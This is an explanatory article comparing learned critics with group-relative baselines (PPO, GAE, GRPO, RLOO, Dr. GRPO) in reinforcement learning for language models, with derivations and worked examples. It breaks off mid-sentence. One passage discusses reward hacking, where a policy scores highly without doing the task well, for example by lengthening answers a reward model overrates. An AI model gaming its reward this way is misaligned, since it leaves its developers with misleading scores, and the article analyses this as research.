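# When a learned critic is needed in reinforcement learning for language models

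## How reinforcement learning scores a language model's answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer to a prompt, a program or another model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to make models follow instructions and to make them better at mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools.

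A score means little without something to compare it with. A score of 0.6 is good on a prompt where the model averages 0.2, but poor on one where it averages 0.9. The algorithm therefore needs an estimate of the expected score. Developers usually either train a second model, called a critic, to predict it, or have the model answer the same prompt several times and average the scores. They have to choose before training starts, because a critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, needs additional memory and can fail in its own ways. People often argue that group averages are enough for well-defined tasks such as mathematics and coding, while a critic is needed for overall evaluation, complex or subjective preferences, single answers and rewards that arrive after many steps. Part of this argument comes from confusing the critic with the reward model, a separate component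 that defines the score.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws the next token from those probabilities. Researchers call this mapping from the text so far to next-token probabilities a *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete answer or attempt at a task that the policy generates during training. In most language-model training, the rollout receives an *outcome reward*, a single number given only at the end.

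For problems with a definite answer, the number can come from a *verifier*, a program or rule that checks the answer. For example, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 1 to any response that contained the correct final answer and 0 to every other in its mathematics experiments. Code takes more work because somebody has to supply the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes collecting 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming-contest sites whose original test cases are not public. The company had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases. It used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

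No program can check whether a story is good or a reply is tactful. For such tasks developers train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt together with a finished answer and puts out one number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model's scores $r$ so that the formula

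$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

gives a high probability to the choices people made. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing.

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the contractors' rankings predicted the preferences of the rest with about 70% accuracy. A reward model is therefore only an approximation of human judgement,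 which is itself inconsistent.

With a *rubric reward*, a judge model scores the answer against criteria written for that particular prompt. This method falls somewhere between checking whether an answer is correct and rating it by preference.

All of these components define what counts as a good answer, and training pushes the policy towards whatever they score highly, even when the score is wrong. A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from, so developers who use one usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (the KL penalty, named after a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities). A rule-based verifier does not have this weakness, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out, and many developers who use one drop the penalty.

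### The policy gradient and the baseline

Nearly every method in this area uses the same update, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the average reward and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of choosing token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and its gradient is the change in the weights that would make this token more likely. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better or worse the token did than expected. The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, by an amount that depends on the advantage's size. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts, in practice taken over a batch.

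The simplest choice is to use the raw reward as the advantage. This gives updates that are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and one leads to a reward of 1.0 and the other to 0.9. Suppose also that a single weight controls the choice, so that the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better token and −0.5 for the worse. With raw rewards, drawing the better token gives an update of +0.5 and drawing the worse one gives −0.45. The average update, +0.025, correctly favors the better token, but it is much smaller than the individual updates, so the algorithm needs many samples to estimate it. Subtracting the average reward, 0.95, first makes the two updates 0.05 × 0.5 and −0.05 × −0.5. Both equal +0.025, so the noise is removed and the average update is unchanged.

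The number subtracted is the *baseline*. It leaves the average alone for a simple reason, which Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on the subject, sets out step by step. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on which token the policy is about to draw,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

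The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A poor baseline can therefore leave or add noise in the update, but it cannot change the average update. The condition on $b$ still matters. It means that $b$ cannot depend on later tokens of the same answer, its final reward, or any feedback that the rest of the answer produces (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *Le Critique*).

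### Measuring the expected score with a group

*Group-relative methods* take the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The cleanest version is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought to preference training for language models. The policy writes $K$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, and each answer's baseline is the average of the others:

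$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, changes these to +1 and −1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. RLOO instead subtracts the mean score of the other three answers, which is 0.67 for a wrong answer, so the wrong answer gets −0.67.

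GRPO's average includes the answer's own reward, which strictly speaking breaks the condition on baselines. Venkatraman and colleagues show that, without the division, GRPO's advantage is always $(K-1)/K$ times RLOO's. This is harmless, because a constant factor acts like a slightly smaller learning rate. In the example, GRPO's advantage is three quarters of 0.67, or 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a less innocent effect, because the factor differs from prompt to prompt. In a group of eight with seven correct answers the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division multiplies every advantage by about 3. In a group that splits four and four, it multiplies them by 2. Prompts that the policy almost always solves, or almost never, gain weight relative to the rest. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* named this a difficulty bias and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, whose advantage is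 simply

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K).$$

GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, which reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO also removes this division.

The division narrows the gap in total advantage between nearly decided and evenly split prompts, but doesn't reverse it. In the seven-to-one group, the lone wrong answer gets −2.65 and the seven correct answers get +0.38 each, so the absolute advantages add up to 5.3. In the even group, each answer gets 1 or −1, for a total of 8. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, overstates the difficulty bias when it describes nearly decided prompts as getting systematically larger advantages than evenly split ones, since that holds only for the lone wrong answer.

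### Predicting the expected score with a critic

A *critic*, or value model, is a learned model of the quantity

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R \mid s_t\big],$$

the reward that the current policy $\pi$ can expect if it carries on from the text $s_t$. The text may be the bare prompt or a half-written answer. Developers usually build a critic from a copy of the language model, with a small extra layer that puts out one number at each position. In the simplest training scheme the critic learns, at every position of a rollout, to predict the reward that the rollout finally got.

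Before the model starts its answer, a critic and GRPO's group mean both estimate the value of the prompt. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) accordingly interprets the group mean as a sampled estimate of that value. GRPO samples a new group of answers for each estimate, while a critic learns from earlier rollouts and can therefore work from a single answer. A critic also makes predictions partway through an answer, which the group mean does not.

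None of this makes a critic a judge of quality.

| Component | What it reads | What it puts out | Where it gets its standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A finished answer | The result of a check | An answer key, a test suite or a rule |
| Reward model | A finished answer | A score | Human or AI preferences, usually collected before this stage of training |
| Critic | A prompt or a partial answer | A forecast of the score | The rewards that the policy's own rollouts receive during training |

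If a strong policy would correctly finish a half-written mathematical proof nine times in ten and a weak one twice in ten, a critic should output 0.9 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second, even though the text is the same. A reward model that scores the finished proof doesn't need to account for which policy wrote it, so it can stay fixed while the policy improves, whereas the critic has to be updated. Because the critic predicts the reward model's scores rather than judging quality independently, an accurate critic will predict high scores for long-winded answers if the reward model favors them.

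Reward models and critics are easy to confuse because they are often built alike. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's critic with the reward model's weights. Some reward models also give an output at every token. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at each position the probability that the answer is correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. An outcome reward model is very similar in form to a critic, but it learns from a fixed set of labelled answers and does not adjust as the policy changes. A process reward model learns from labels that mark whether each step is correct, whereas a critic estimates how well the current policy is likely to finish from that point.

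*DeepSeekMath* shows that a reward model and a critic are separate components. Its GRPO run had no critic, but it used a reward model to score each sampled answer before the group comparison. The paper says comparing answers within a group suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. Needing a reward model to score subjective work is therefore not a reason to add a critic.

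### PPO and generalized advantage estimation

The standard way to use a critic is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. Part of PPO has nothing to do with the critic. Training usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so a gap opens between the version of the policy that wrote an answer and the version that learns from it. This gap is the *policy lag*. PPO tracks it with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy drew it, and maximises

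$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was, raising its probability further does not increase the formula's value. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO scored 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with no limit. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the source of $\hat{A}_t$.

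In PPO that source is usually Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction over one action:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that moment, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which language-model training commonly sets to 1. With an outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero until the end. Each $\delta_t$ is then just the new prediction minus the old one, and the last is the actual reward minus the last prediction. (InstructGPT-style training also puts the KL penalty into $r_t$ at each token, which adds small terms along the way.) GAE adds up the present change and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

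$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{j}\,\delta_{t+j},$$

where $j$ counts actions from the present one, which has $j = 0$.

When $\lambda = 1$ and there is no discount, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic serves only as a baseline. When $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is $\delta_t$, the change in prediction over a single action, and only the last action's estimate includes the real reward.

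One of the wrong answers in the group that scored 1, 0, 0 and 1 might have three steps, each treated as one action. A critic predicts a final reward of 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and the actual reward is 0. So the answer began well, went wrong in the second step and did not recover.

| Source of the advantage | Step one | Step two | Step three |
|---|---|---|---|
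| Group mean | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0.95$ | −0.45 | −0.79 | −0.2 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The one-step advantages in the last row add up to −0.5, which is also the advantage that the group mean gives every step. They always add up to the final reward minus the first prediction. At $\lambda = 0$, the critic divides that total among the steps, so the good opening gets credit and the second step gets most of the blame. This is *credit assignment*, working out which parts of an answer caused its reward.

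With $\lambda = 1$, the good first step still gets −0.5 on this rollout, as it would with the group mean. Both methods reveal the step's merit only over many rollouts. If the critic is right, 80% of the answers that begin with this step end correctly and earn it +0.5, and the other 20% earn it −0.5, which averages to +0.3. A low $\lambda$ gives the step +0.3 immediately by relying on the critic's estimate. But if the critic is wrong and the true chance of success after step one is 0.3, the step is harmful, with a true advantage of −0.2, and $\lambda = 0$ reinforces it every time it appears. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of error, bias, worse than noise because it can't be averaged away with more samples.

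In practice, an action is usually a single token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change in prediction a hundred tokens later therefore counts for only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of its size. Even when $\lambda$ seems close to 1, the final reward can have almost no effect on how the first tokens of a long answer are scored. For this reason, some recent recipes, such as the one in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), set $\lambda$ according to the answer's length.

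### From PPO to GRPO

InstructGPT's combination of PPO, a reward model and a critic set the pattern for the first years. It required a lot of memory and computation. Lambert counts four models in memory at once (the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty), two of which are being trained. OpenAI used only reward models of 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable, which made the larger models less suitable as the critic. In February 2024, two papers argued for doing without a critic. *DeepSeekMath* objected to the memory and computation needed for a second model of comparable size, and added that a critic is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. Ahmadian and colleagues tested PPO on preference data and found that reward fell steadily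 as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, which makes PPO rely more on the critic. In their experiments, plain policy-gradient training beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate. These tasks gave one reward per reply and started from a strong model, conditions in which noise is already low. *DeepSeek-R1* later reported a similar sensitivity to $\lambda$ on reasoning tasks, where PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and came close to it at $\lambda = 1$.

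After R1, GRPO became the usual choice for reasoning models. It removes the critic, one of the four models used in PPO. A verifier can replace the reward model, and without a KL penalty there is no need for a reference model, which leaves only the policy. But GRPO has to sample multiple answers to each question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question, and every token in an answer still got the same advantage.

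## What a critic can change and what it cannot

Advice on choosing between PPO and GRPO is often based on the type of task. Oakland University's teaching page *GRPO* rates PPO "best for general RLHF alignment" and GRPO "best for reasoning RL". RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses scores from a reward model trained on people's preferences, and reasoning RL trains on problems with checkable answers.

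The case for this advice rests on four claims about critics. A critic supposedly evaluates an answer overall, whereas a group comparison shows only which of several answers did better. It supposedly also copes better with complex or subjective preferences. It can work with a single answer rather than several. And it can trace a reward that arrives after hundreds of steps back to the steps that led to it. Mathematics and coding supposedly need none of this, because an answer key or test suite clearly shows whether an answer is correct, and generating a few more short answers takes little compute.

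Researchers have defended strong versions of these claims. *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good critic reduces the effect of noise in the reward and gives "denser and more robust supervision than the reward model". *T1* (2026), a paper on training an agent to use a computer terminal, argues that group baselines need more resources as tasks get longer, since every comparison takes several complete attempts. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) objects that group methods give every token in an answer the same credit, so a later mistake also reduces the credit given to correct opening steps.

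The mathematics of the policy gradient counts heavily against the claims about overall evaluation and preferences, but it supports the claim about single answers. It also implies that whether the claim about long tasks is true depends on how accurate the critic is.

### Why a baseline adds no preferences

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update for a single token unchanged. But an answer may contain thousands of tokens, and a critic makes a new prediction at each one, so a proof that the critic also leaves the average update unchanged has to cover the whole answer.

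At position $t$ the critic reads the text so far, $s_t$, and predicts $V(s_t)$. It does this before the policy draws the next token, so the prediction is the same number whichever token comes next. Its share of the update, $-V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, therefore averages zero, as for any valid baseline. This holds for every possible text $s_t$, so it also holds on average over the texts that the policy writes, and adding up the positions gives zero again. For a complete answer with final reward $R$, therefore,

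$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R - V(s_t)\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The critic drops out of the average update even if it is inaccurate. In the earlier example of two equally likely tokens with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a wildly inaccurate baseline of 100 turns the two possible updates into −49.5 and +49.55. Their average is still +0.025, but each update is now about 2,000 times as large as the average, so the algorithm would need an enormous number of samples to find the right direction. The critic can also read a reference answer that the policy cannot see without changing the average update, because the reference answer doesn't depend on the next token.

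The left-hand side of the equation is the update with $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline. Suppose a developer trains a policy twice, once with a critic that gives high values to tactful replies and once with one whose values don't depend on tact. At any given point in training, the average update is the same with both critics. The policy learns to be tactful only if the reward $R$ is higher for tactful replies. To make a policy fit a complicated preference better, a developer has to improve the reward model or the rubric.

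Shan and colleagues make the related argument that critics resist reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly without doing the task well, because a critic's predictions leave the objective unchanged on average. This protects only against the critic's own errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, $\mathbb{E}[R]$ rises with length, and the average update pushes towards longer answers whatever the critic predicts.

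The same point limits how well a critic can filter noisy rewards, as Zhu and colleagues propose. With $\lambda = 1$, the observed reward enters every advantage in full, including its noise. A critic can filter that noise only if its predictions replace part of the reward, which requires a lower $\lambda$. The dialogue experiments in *VRPO* also give little support to critics in general, because an ordinary critic barely helped. With a noisy reward model, both GRPO, which has no critic, and ordinary PPO collapsed, to final averages of 36.17% and 40.13%, while PPO with the specially trained critic reached 83.80%.

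Other advice for subjective tasks doesn't involve a critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GRPO for exact, checkable rewards and GOPO for scores from a learned reward model. Like GRPO, GOPO compares answers within a group, but it uses only their ranks. The rationale is that a reward model's ordering of answers is trustworthy, while the size of its scores is arbitrary.

The proof concerns the average update at one moment, so it does not imply that two training runs with different critics reach the same result. A run takes a limited number of noisy steps, and a run with a better baseline can make much more progress in the same number. Practical training also departs from the plain policy gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that policy lag, averaging over tokens and the AdamW optimizer all weaken the connection between an accurate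 gradient and progress in training.

### How critic errors enter when lambda is below 1

Below $\lambda = 1$ the guarantee no longer holds. Wei and colleagues write GAE as a mixture of estimates that look different distances ahead. With an outcome reward and no discount, the estimate that looks $k$ tokens ahead is

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t),$$

and the one that looks all the way to the end is $R - V(s_t)$. If $D$ tokens remain, GAE gives each shorter estimate a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ and the final one a weight of $\lambda^{D-1}$. The subtracted term $V(s_t)$ is an ordinary baseline, so errors in it cancel on average. The added term $V(s_{t+k})$ is different, because the critic computes it from text that already includes the chosen token. If the critic overrates what follows one token and not what follows another, the error favors the first token.

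For example, a policy might open its answers in a confident or a plain style with equal probability, and be right half the time with either. A critic mistakenly predicts 0.6 after the confident opening, 0.5 after the plain one and 0.55 for the bare prompt. If the opening counts as one action and $\lambda = 0$, the confident opening gets an advantage of +0.05 and the plain one −0.05, so training makes the policy sound more confident even though style doesn't affect the reward. With $\lambda = 1$, both openings get an average advantage of −0.05, so training favors neither.

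At intermediate values of $\lambda$, the share of the critic's error that reaches the opening's advantage depends on how long the error lasts. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 101 tokens to go, more than 99% of the error reaches it if the critic overrates the confident answer until the end, and about 40% does if the error disappears after ten tokens. A critic can therefore introduce a preference that came from neither the annotators nor the verifier, but only through prediction error. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a perfect critic would introduce none at any $\lambda$, but they advise against low values for language models and use $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments.

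Collecting more answers doesn't cure this. When a batch contains $B$ independent answers, the average squared error of the update is

$$\|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{\text{variance of one answer's update}}{B},$$

and a larger batch shrinks only the second term. Many optimizers largely ignore the length of the update, so Wei and colleagues study its direction. They approximate the expected cosine between the batch update and the true gradient (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) as

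$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the estimated and true gradients that an unlimited batch would reach, and $\nu$ measures noise. Suppose a critic-based estimator has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group estimator has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 16 answers per batch, the critic-based estimator is closer to the true gradient, with a cosine of 0.30 compared with 0.20 for the group estimator. The cosines are equal at about 433 answers, and the group estimator is closer for larger batches, reaching 0.95 compared with 0.79 at 4,096 answers.

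Wei and colleagues checked this account on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. PPO's limit $c$ was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 on, and PPO had less noise than GRPO in 66 of 90 comparisons. In their simulated control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of the version that relied only lightly on the critic's later predictions, so the baseline provided nearly all the benefit on these tasks. However, the policies were small networks, and the study did not make the same gradient measurements on a language model.

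### Overall evaluation is still relative

A critic trains on many prompts and scores them on one scale, which a single group of answers to one prompt cannot provide. It might predict 0.9 for an easy question and 0.2 for a hard one. But the update uses the reward minus the prediction. If the critic is calibrated, so that its prediction for a prompt equals the policy's average score on that prompt, the advantages for that prompt average zero. Each advantage then shows whether an answer scored above that average, as a group comparison does.

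If every answer to a prompt scores 0.9 and the critic predicts 0.9, each answer's advantage is zero. GRPO also gives zero, because the group mean is 0.9. Neither method can show that a better answer exists if the policy never generates it.

A critic that lags behind the policy might predict only 0.7. Every answer would then get an extra 0.2, but the proof shows that adding a constant has no effect on average. In any one batch, the update raises the probability of the answers the policy happened to sample and lowers the probability of the rest, but another batch would raise different ones.

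A good judge is also not necessarily a good critic. Shan and colleagues found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter model they were training, predicted the smaller model's success poorly without enough information about that model. Their critic's prompt therefore includes the smaller model's size and a running average of its rewards.

A critic's broader experience can provide a less noisy baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the leave-one-out baseline equals the prompt's value on average. For right-or-wrong rewards with a success rate $p$, a baseline from $K-1$ other answers has a variance of $p(1-p)/(K-1)$. With eight answers and $p = 0.5$, its typical error is about 0.19, and replacing it with a perfect prediction would reduce the variance of each advantage by only one eighth. With two answers per prompt, the same replacement would halve the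 variance. At the level of the whole prompt, a critic therefore adds little when groups are large, but it adds more when groups are small or when its predictions change usefully during an answer.

### Groups with identical rewards

When all answers in a group get the same reward, each equals the mean and the advantages are zero. For right-or-wrong rewards this happens with probability

$$p^K + (1-p)^K.$$

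At a success rate of 90%, the probability that eight sampled answers are all correct or all wrong is 43%, nearly all of it from groups in which every answer is correct. The probability is below 1% at a success rate of 50% and rises to 92% at 1% or 99%.

Such groups waste sampling, but they have little effect on the average update. A critic that predicts 0.9 for the prompt would give each answer in an all-correct group an advantage of +0.1, which is small because the critic already rated a correct answer as likely. Correct answers push the policy, on average, in the direction $\nabla p / p$, so the all-correct groups supply 0.43 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 5%, of the critic's average update. A leave-one-out baseline gets no signal from the eight answers in an all-correct group, but it makes up the difference through larger advantages in the mixed groups.

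On hard prompts, the waste can last for most of a run. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliably researchers can label prompts by difficulty, found that with groups of eight, easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 training steps per run, while prompts in the hardest category contributed to 2.14. *T1* cites the same problem as a reason to prefer PPO, because on difficult terminal tasks the attempts in most groups all fail or all succeed, and the few mixed groups dominate the update. A critic helps there if it has learned which partial attempts are promising. But if the policy never succeeds and the critic correctly predicts zero throughout, it also gives every step an advantage of zero.

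Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied the mixed groups. A mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its mean, which serves as the baseline, is at least 0.125. If the policy's true success rate is 0.05, that baseline is always too high. More generally, the mean of mixed groups is too high on average for prompts with a success rate below one half and too low for those above it. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. For groups of up to eight and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, the group advantage is below the true one more than 78% of the time. Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error.

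At a true success rate of 0.1, mixed groups of eight have an average success rate of 0.176, and a correct answer gets an average advantage of about 0.79 instead of 0.9. This shortfall is only a matter of scale. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is always $(K-1)/K$ times the leave-one-out advantage, and 7/8 of 0.9 is about 0.79. A leave-one-out baseline restores the 0.9. With that baseline, wrong answers in mixed groups get too large a penalty, averaging −0.19 instead of −0.1, but wrong answers in all-wrong groups get none, so the average over all wrong answers is −0.1.

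Yang and colleagues say that the bias exists only among mixed groups and that the group mean is right on average over all groups. They also report consistent gains on five mathematics benchmarks from a method that gives hard prompts more weight. Since the undivided group advantage has no overall bias to correct, those gains probably come from changing priorities to give the model extra practice on hard prompts.

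### How GRPO changes the weight of each prompt

Dividing by the standard deviation does alter the average update. For a prompt with a success rate $p$, the update without the division averages $\nabla p$, apart from the constant factor. In a very large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

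As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, while Dr. GRPO increases the average of $p$. Both averages are highest when the policy solves every prompt. Until then, GRPO gives more weight to a small improvement in $p$ when the prompt is very easy or very hard.

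The formula overstates the effect for the group sizes developers use. In a group of eight, the division never multiplies an advantage by more than about 3. The weights are much flatter when all possible groups of eight are counted, including the uniform ones, which contribute nothing.

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of eight with identical rewards | Weight in very large groups | Weight in groups of eight |
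|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 10.1 | 2.6 |

Dr. GRPO's weight is the same in every row. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found a similarly mild effect in practice. Among groups with mixed rewards, the division multiplied advantages by an average of 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for the easy ones. The hard prompts seldom produced a mixed group, and this mattered more than the division.

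PPO implementations often rescale advantages too, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that they typically do so across a whole batch. All prompts in the batch are then scaled by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. Unlike a critic at $\lambda = 1$, standard GRPO changes these weights and therefore the training objective.

### Questions for experiments

When a developer trains on one answer per prompt, a critic's prediction can replace the comparison with other answers to that prompt, though a verifier or reward model still has to score the answer. *T1* argues that a critic lets developers spread the same number of attempts across more tasks. The mathematics doesn't establish how much this helps in practice, which depends on whether the critic's predictions are good enough to replace the missing comparisons.

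The type of reward could matter even though a baseline does not change which answers score higher. An answer key gives every correct answer the same score, but a reward model may give slightly different scores to equally good answers. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can magnify those differences when it is small. Using a critic avoids that division, but the critic still learns from the same imperfect scores.

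Task length is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a critic to help. Wei and colleagues show that when one final reward multiplies the gradient of every action, the upper bound on the update's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. *Learning Without Critics?*, which tested GRPO on classical control problems, concluded that learned critics remain essential for long tasks. Wei and colleagues found that whether a critic helps also depends on batch size. On Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a simulated pendulum, they compared Dr. GRPO with a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. Dr. GRPO led from a batch of 4 attempts upward when each attempt had 5 actions, but it needed 256 attempts to take the lead at 25 actions and 65,536 at 200.

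## Training when each prompt gets only one answer

A user who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter usually reads and reacts to only one reply. An agent that has sent an email or changed a live database can't go back and try the task again from the same starting point. Other tasks can be repeated, but doing so is impractical, for example because each attempt takes hours. In all these cases the developer has one rollout per prompt, and group-relative methods don't work. In a group of one, the mean reward is the answer's own reward, so GRPO's advantage is always zero, and RLOO has no other rewards to average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to train with a critic when feedback comes from a live environment.

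Mathematics problems can be repeated at will, but a developer may still choose one answer per prompt for efficiency. A budget of 128 rollouts covers 16 prompts eight times or 128 prompts once. If a batch holds $N$ rollouts with $K$ per prompt, the variance of the average update is

$$\frac{K\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{N}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{between}}^2$ measures how much the ideal update differs from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ measures the noise among answers to the same prompt. For a baseline of fixed quality, one answer per prompt ($K = 1$) is best. For example, if the between-prompt variance is 1 and the within-prompt variance is 20, 128 different prompts with one answer each give a variance of 0.16, while 16 prompts with eight answers each give 0.22.

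But the noise within a prompt depends on the baseline. If giving up the group doubles it to 40, the variance with 128 different prompts rises to 0.32, and the eightfold arrangement wins. The efficiency argument therefore holds only if something else can estimate the expected score about as well as the group did. (Single answers have another advantage on long tasks, because no finished answer has to wait for the slowest one in its group.)

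### What is missing without a group

When each prompt gets only one answer, a verifier or reward model can still score it without a critic. But training also needs an estimate of the expected score to compare it with, and there is no group of answers to provide one. This estimate doesn't have to come from a neural network. Any number that doesn't depend on the answer is a valid baseline, and several substitutes take much less compute than a critic.

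### Averages of past rewards

The simplest substitute is the average of all rewards so far. Ahmadian and colleagues write it as

$$b_{\text{MA}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x^s, y^s),$$

where $x^s$ and $y^s$ are the prompt and answer at training step $s$. They trace it to Ronald Williams's 1992 work on REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. A developer who wants the average to keep up with the policy can restrict it to a window of recent rewards.

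The weakness of using the average reward as a baseline is that every prompt gets the same one. If the policy solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is 0.5. A correct answer to an easy prompt then gets an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong answer to a hard prompt gets −0.5, although both outcomes were likely. These errors cancel on average, as with any valid baseline, but they add noise to every batch.

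A separate record for each prompt removes this problem. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, a method known as SPO, keep two running counts per prompt, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures. After an answer with reward $r$ of 0 or 1, the counts and the estimated success rate $\hat{v}$ become

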